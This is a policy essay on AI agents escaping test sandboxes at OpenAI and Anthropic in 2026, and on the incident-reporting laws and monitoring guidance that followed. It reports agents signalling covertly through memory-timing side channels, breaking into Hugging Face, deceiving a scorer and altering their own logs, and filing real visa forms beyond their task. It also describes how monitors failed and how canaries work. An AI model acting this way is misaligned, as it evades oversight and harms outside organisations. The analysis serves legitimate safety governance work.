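OpenAI learned the most about what needed fixing during the September pause. It told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes agents in separate sandboxes that exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, with no network connection or shared file. After the summer, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for jobs such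 as logging and authentication. Its agents found weaknesses in almost every service involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on October 1, but with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. This change may matter more than the 11-day pause, because it has no end date and affects every later model. OpenAI said that its agents had found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no route. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced several more vulnerabilities in late October.

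Anthropic used its summer pause to change how it and its partners run hacking tests. It now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape from the sandbox before the real test, under close supervision and with no internet connection. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since agents look for other ways through when it doesn't, and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and might mislead the model about where it is.

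In October Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In staff tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic sensibly kept the restriction anyway, because developers can always tune a tool to catch cases they already know about.

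None of these pauses stopped a company's work on advanced AI altogether. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping."

### What earlier detection makes possible

Developers can take most of the same steps after an incident as after a test. What they lose by waiting depends on the step.

A training fault takes more work to fix the later a developer finds it. When Anthropic saw Mythos Preview performing for an imaginary reviewer in February, it discarded three days of training. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it detected a tendency to cheat for rewards only late in training. In the spring of 2026 it discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It rebuilt the system during its month-long freeze in April. A developer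 that learns of such a fault from a customer has to repair or replace a model that people already rely on.

Safeguards are more useful if they are in place before release. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the testers had switched them off. OpenAI learned only from the break-in that its own tests needed comparable protection.

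A developer can also limit who gets a model, which is far easier before release than after. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users. After release, a developer can still withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model whose files people have downloaded.

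Limited access can also reveal a fault while few people are exposed to it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI gave some staff restricted use of a model built for long tasks. When the model found many stuck programs, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that system, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI concluded that use reveals behaviour that pre-deployment tests miss, and it closed the gaps it found before giving more staff access.

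Affected parties benefit most from an early warning. If a test reveals a flaw in a browser, the maker can repair it before anyone attacks. After a break-in, the victim can only change its passwords and find out what the intruder took. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations, after the fact, of unauthorised activity by its agents.

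Other developers can use a warning from either a test or an incident. OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and details OpenAI published let Anthropic simulate the break-in.

### Whether someone acts

The case for early testing assumes that developers will act on the results. The clearest support for this is what Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, before it knew about any of its break-ins. Besides freezing its training exercises, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and some researchers to safeguards, and had its product teams pause most new features. It did so partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded thieves. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

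That effort began early and took substantial resources, but Anthropic says it did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In such tests, its models gained access to other organisations' systems through connections left open by mistake.

Developers have responded less well to weaker signals. In June, OpenAI's staff let the agents keep running after seeing them misuse the package server. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. This mistake is easy to make because false alarms are common.

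Competition gives developers another reason not to act. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

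The argument has some force, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make it, and most probably do. If they all act on it, none of them will pause. Anthropic's later conduct somewhat weakens the criticism, since it halted some work that summer without having promised to. In August it also called for a coordinated, externally verifiable way to slow the whole industry. But it has not had to decide whether to stop for a long time while a competitor catches up.

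*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model in which each developer gains from arriving first, while everyone shares the risk that its speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing developers get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they all followed a common rule on how much of their resources goes into research. Restraint by one developer does not slow the race in this model, because each of the others still gains just as much from speeding up.

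Gan also finds that the developers would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. This is more radical than sharing safety warnings because it would give rivals, and possibly criminals, the discoveries that make models better.

### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, assumes two competing laboratories, each with its own early warning system that the other can't see. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

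The paper calls the first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after the conditions that produced that state have changed. The laboratories fear falling behind in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they would act. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together.

An invented example shows how competition can raise the level of risk at which a laboratory will act (the numbers are not from the paper). Suppose a disaster would cost each of two laboratories 100, and a safety project that would prevent it costs 5. A laboratory that does the project alone also loses 20 by falling behind. If both act, the project is worthwhile for each once the risk exceeds 5%, but a laboratory that expects to act alone needs a risk above 25%. If both receive a warning that puts the risk at 15%, each would be better off if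 they both acted, but neither will go first.

The second result is that a laboratory's warning to a rival is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to make the danger look worse, and the rival knows this. If the laboratory discloses only the evidence that makes a warning seem severe, the rival may stop believing what it shares.

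The false-alarm figures from the previous section give a sense of how much credibility is at stake. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a laboratory announces one test beforehand and the model fails it, the chance that the model is dangerous is 64%. Now suppose that the laboratory runs ten independent tests and mentions only a failure. Almost every dangerous model would fail at least one, but so would 40% of safe models. The chance of danger is then

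0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 22%

A rival that doesn't know how many tests the laboratory ran can't tell which figure applies. Laboratories could reduce this problem by announcing their tests in advance, publishing all the results, or letting an outsider repeat the tests.

The model is simplified and has only two laboratories, fewer than in the real race. OpenAI and Anthropic also behaved better in July 2026 than the model might suggest. Anthropic took OpenAI's announcement seriously enough to search its own records within two days. But the disclosure embarrassed OpenAI, so Anthropic had little reason to suspect exaggeration, and it could check its own transcripts for the same fault. According to the paper, a laboratory is likely to believe a warning under conditions close to these.

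### Which warnings persuade people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for evidence that would change minds about AI risk. It brought together 22 forecasters and experts, half of them worried and half sceptical. The worried half gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical half gave 0.12%. The participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts.

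One of the strongest of these questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But neither side moved far towards the other during the study. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point.

That average includes the chance that the answer changes little, so a clearly alarming finding could have an effect larger than one point. The study also involved very few people and predates the incidents of 2026. Still, it gives little reason to think that a single evaluation will settle an argument between people who start so far apart. They may accept the same test result but disagree about what it implies.

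Some people conclude that the world will act only after visible harm, and that a limited disaster would do for AI what Chernobyl did for nuclear power. There is some historical support for this. US aviation set up its near-miss reports only after the TWA crash, and the NRC set up its precursor programme only after Three Mile Island. At OpenAI, signs of trouble in May and June did not stop the tests, but a break-in at another company did.

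*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster alone would not be enough to slow a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). In its model, the winner of the race takes nearly everything. A disaster may persuade the competitors that the danger is greater than they thought, but it doesn't change what they gain by winning. It can even speed up the race if each competitor believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, because letting the rival win now looks more dangerous. A disaster helps only if it leads to new rules that change the rewards, such as making developers pay for harm or share a windfall.

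There is also direct evidence that developers don't always need to see harm before they act. Anthropic discarded training in February because of how a model behaved in its code comments, although nobody outside the company had been harmed. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 because of test results, but this is weaker evidence because the decision came eight days after an agent had escaped from a training run, while the heads of both companies were publicly calling for a slower pace. The incidents had probably made OpenAI quicker to take a bad test result seriously.

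## What regulators require to be tested and reported

OpenAI assessed Astra largely by its own rules. Several governments have passed laws that limit companies' freedom to do this. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. In California, New York and the EU, companies mostly don't have to report an incident until serious harm has occurred, so these laws would have given little warning of the 2026 break-ins.

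### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

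A developer that sets itself an undemanding framework therefore has easy duties. It can also change the framework, as OpenAI was doing while it assessed Astra, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

New York's law is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and that fees on developers will pay for a new office to enforce the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

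KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California has since passed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state register of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported.

The EU's 2024 AI Act is stricter about testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, gives more detail and covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks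 and harmful manipulation.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers test? | Whatever their own framework sets out | Whatever their own safety plan sets out | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing |
| What must they report? | "Critical safety incidents", and summaries of internal-use assessments | "Critical safety incidents" | "Serious incidents" |
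| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast? | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Do near-misses count? | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Probably as in California, since New York aligned key definitions | Not under the Act's definition |
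| Do training and internal tests count? | Yes, if the event is serious enough | Internal use does, if the event is serious enough | Less clear for a model that is not on the market |
| Who checks? | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation | The new office and the attorney general | The AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |

### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

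OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in at Hugging Face, but California officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
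- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The break-in injured nobody, so neither the weights provision nor the loss-of-control provision applied. The agents' conduct meets only part of the catastrophic-risk provision. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. But the risk must also be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the break-in caused nothing close to that.

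The deception provision is the only one that doesn't require harm, and officials could have argued either way about whether it applied. Hundreds of agents tried to deceive the scorer, and some altered the record of their own actions. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the exercises to bring out hacking skills, not deception. But fooling a scorer may not amount to subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, and a materially increased risk of catastrophe would be hard to demonstrate because no agreed method exists for calculating one.

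*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the governor vetoed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is defending his own bill, but its wording supports him. SB 1047 would have counted it as an incident if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

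The European definition sets no minimum number of victims or level of financial loss. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes credentials and private files can plausibly meet that standard, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The code of practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day deadline. It is unclear from either text whether OpenAI had to report the break-in or chose to, partly because one of the models involved was never meant for release.

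### Deadlines that start with discovery

If the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 23 under New York's law, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 under California's law, counting from the day it discovered the attack. It told the public on July 21, so none of these deadlines would have required an earlier warning.

A duty to report near-misses could have alerted a regulator before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on July 11. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the company's package server as a message board. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by June 30, while a 15-day rule would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 12, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face. This assumes that staff would have recognised what they saw as a near-miss, which a legal definition might have helped them do.

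California's deadline also doesn't address slow detection, because the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took at least six months to discover the January break-in by an early Claude model. Even if that event had been serious enough to report, the 15 days would have started only in August. If a developer never searches its records, they may never begin. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, so it doesn't limit how long the victim waits to be told.

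As a partial remedy, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This is a considerable change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed state legislation. But the proposal would not cover an agent that invents people to deceive a software maintainer, as Mythos 5 did in the UK's tests, unless the deception also threatened confidential data.

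### The federal government's requests

The federal government has relied mainly on requests. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

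A stronger demand came after Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions. In one case, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by announcing on October 9 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm.

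Later events suggest that developers had no legal duty to comply, despite the word "must". Days after the demand, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting such events. On October 16 three federal agencies invited developers to share much the same information voluntarily. That invitation would have been largely unnecessary if developers already had a legal duty to disclose every incident. The demand may still have some effect, because companies that want federal contracts or goodwill have reason to comply.

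### The ten practices of October 16

The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security.

Two of the practices concern detection. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what they involve:

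1. Define in advance the security boundary and the permitted actions for each agent, so that a monitor has something to check against.
2. Watch four layers: the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. Monitors should cover the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as its actions, and some should work in real time.
3. Place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.
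4. Keep agents away from the monitors and the logs.
5. Attack the monitors deliberately to find their weaknesses, and treat anything they read as a possible attempt to exploit them.

Several of these steps match failures from 2026. One of Anthropic's monitors cleared its most worrying break-in because it relied on the model's reasoning. A separate check on network traffic would not have depended on that reasoning. OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the security tool that had caught them. Epoch AI's decoy shows that a canary can work, although the intended victim had planted it.

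The agencies also want people to verify the key facts of an incident, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family. The cross-checks would help with the bias that Lynch and colleagues found in Claude models judging other Claude models, but not with mistakes that models from different developers share.

Three practices concern reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with those responding to the attack. They should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Those reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, not just list the systems it entered. Finally, developers should inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as quoted by The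 Vanguard USA.

The guide covers more kinds of events than the state laws, including near-misses and events during training and internal tests. It also asks developers to notify victims. The security executive writing in TechRadar still argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The notification advice answers part of his complaint, but victims can't make developers follow it.

The practices may gain legal force indirectly. According to the National Law Review, courts and others will probably use them as a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A company that ignored them could find it harder to defend itself after an incident.

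NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident response guide, with one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It has set no deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the work is hard partly because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.

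### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief starts from the fact that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, their victims and government testers. Reporting laws already existed but did not bring these events to light. The brief makes seven recommendations, given here with what each would have changed in 2026:

1. **Include near-misses in mandatory reporting.** Regulators might have heard about OpenAI's package server in June.
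2. **Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.** All the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened at these stages.
3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses.** OpenAI could then not have limited its outside investigators to 18 days of events.
4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** Hugging Face spent a week not knowing whose agents had attacked it.
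5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** Investigators found the Claude break-ins only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.
6. **Try out safe-harbour arrangements that encourage candid, early reports.** A safe harbour protects people who report from some of the legal consequences.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** OpenAI's repair of its server in early July left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

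Sharing lessons could matter more than reporting to any one government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, describes incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. No law required the OpenAI announcement that prompted Anthropic's search. From 2027, California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year, which is too slow to prompt a similar search.

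The recommendations do little to ensure that developers detect problems. A developer can report only what it has noticed, and preserving data doesn't oblige anyone to read it. The recommendations would also need a duty to monitor or to search the records, along the lines OpenAI proposed.

### Whether candid reports will end up in court

An honest report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want to prove the same facts.

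On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI had published an account of such signs, with dates, in August. The company replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. Other developers may conclude that any detailed account they publish will be used against them.

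But the lawsuit is also about a lack of candour. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading the public and failing to provide details of dozens of other incidents. Bonta brought the case partly under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses in general. A developer therefore can't escape a lawsuit just because an event falls below SB 53's threshold. If it conceals the event and is found out, the concealment may become part of the case.

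Simple arithmetic shows how strong the temptation to conceal can be. Suppose that a report would expose a developer to liability L. If the developer stays silent, there is a chance r that the event comes out anyway, and it then faces L plus a fine F for not reporting. Reporting is cheaper if

L < r(L + F), or L < rF / (1 − r)

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million. If a hidden event has an even chance of coming out, reporting is cheaper only when the expected liability is below $1 million. If the chance is one in five, the limit falls to $250,000. A safe harbour that removed 90% of the liability for developers who report would change this completely. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, reporting would then be cheaper whatever the size of L. (The example leaves out reputation, conscience and employees who talk, all of which make silence riskier.)

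California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets and avoids some embarrassment. But the attorney general can pass the reports to other government bodies, and nothing in the law prevents their use in a lawsuit, so the exemption is not a safe harbour. New York's law gives wider access to incident reports than California's, according to the State Senate.

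A National Law Review article suggests that developers have lawyers direct their investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible for the company, but it may keep the most useful findings from regulators and rivals.

A good safe harbour would be narrow. US aviation's version excludes crimes and accidents. For AI, a regulator could waive fines if a developer promptly and fully reports a near-miss. Victims could still seek compensation, and the developer would have to fix the fault. A developer that reported late or left out what its staff knew would lose the protection. Bonta's case could probably still go ahead under such a rule, because it concerns an actual break-in.

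SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. This makes engineers less likely to lose their jobs for reporting a near-miss. But the protection doesn't cover everyone who might notice a problem, and a report of something like a strange note on a package server might not qualify.

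### Open models and deployed agents

Rules for large developers can miss dangerous systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents, because an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. They consider OpenAI's break-in less worrying than a demonstration at the University of Toronto in June, in which researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

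Anyone can download and run an open model, and nobody has to tell its developer what happens. The developer may never learn of an incident, so a law that required only developers to report would fail even if they all complied. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents. They also want shared standards for reports and for the analyses that follow an incident, because none exist yet for AI incidents. They warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this problem.

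The largest developers are arguably still the best place to start, because they train the most capable models, hold the transcripts, and there are few of them to supervise. SB 53 also lets members of the public, including outside victims, report critical safety incidents, but smaller incidents don't qualify. A simple shared form for reporting these confidentially would help, since a small company that runs an agent has less legal help than OpenAI and more to fear from admitting a mistake.

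### What reporting costs

The first incident report under SB 53 costs little to prepare because it needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and a note of whether internal use was involved. Finding and investigating incidents costs far more. The outside review of OpenAI's transcripts, for example, used $400,000 of computing time. Developers have to do some of this work anyway to make safe products, but a small company could not afford it, which is one argument for limiting the heaviest duties to firms with high revenues.

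Overlapping laws add to the cost of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that New York's changes may make compliance easier for developers that operate in several states. California can also accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict, and Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York, but no such mandatory federal rule exists yet for control incidents. A single confidential report that satisfied every authority would remove much of the duplication.

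Too many reports could also overwhelm a regulator. If companies had to report every alarm, Anthropic's wider search alone would have produced 9.2 million reports. The federal definition avoids this by covering only "significant" actions. A regulator could also require an individual report only after a person had confirmed the event, and let companies count routine alarms in a quarterly summary. Matias and Zhang recommend making reporting less burdensome because they think New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. A safe harbour and a short form would each remove one of those reasons.

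### What regulators could do with earlier warning

SB 53 does not require the state to approve a model before release. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks the law, but even the maximum of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. If a regulator had good test results before release, it could set conditions instead. For example, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, but it chose that condition itself and can drop it. A regulator could have made the condition binding until new tests showed that wider access was safe.

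Test results could also keep the legal thresholds up to date. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face break-in. Evidence that a model can attack a defended network, or deceives people in simulations, would be a good reason to lower the reporting threshold.

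Regulators could also use test results to decide which models to inspect. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and a test raises 125 alarms, 80 of them correct. An inspector with time for 125 models would find about 12 or 13 dangerous ones by choosing at random, but 80 by following the alarms. However, the 20 dangerous models that passed the test would not be inspected. Some random inspections are therefore worth the loss of efficiency, particularly if models are learning to recognise tests.

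To do any of this, regulators need access to models before release, with the safeguards off, and to complete transcripts from training and internal use. Developers can refuse or narrow voluntary access, as OpenAI did with its outside investigators. Regulators also need staff who can design such tests and challenge a developer's explanation of a bad result. The UK government has built such a team at its AI Security Institute, and New York's fees could pay for one.

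The third need is the legal power to demand evidence, order independent tests, and delay or restrict a release. The EU's AI Office has the strongest such powers among the regulators compared here. California has to go to court. It sued OpenAI 128 days after the agents entered Hugging Face, asking a judge to make the company change how it tests its models.
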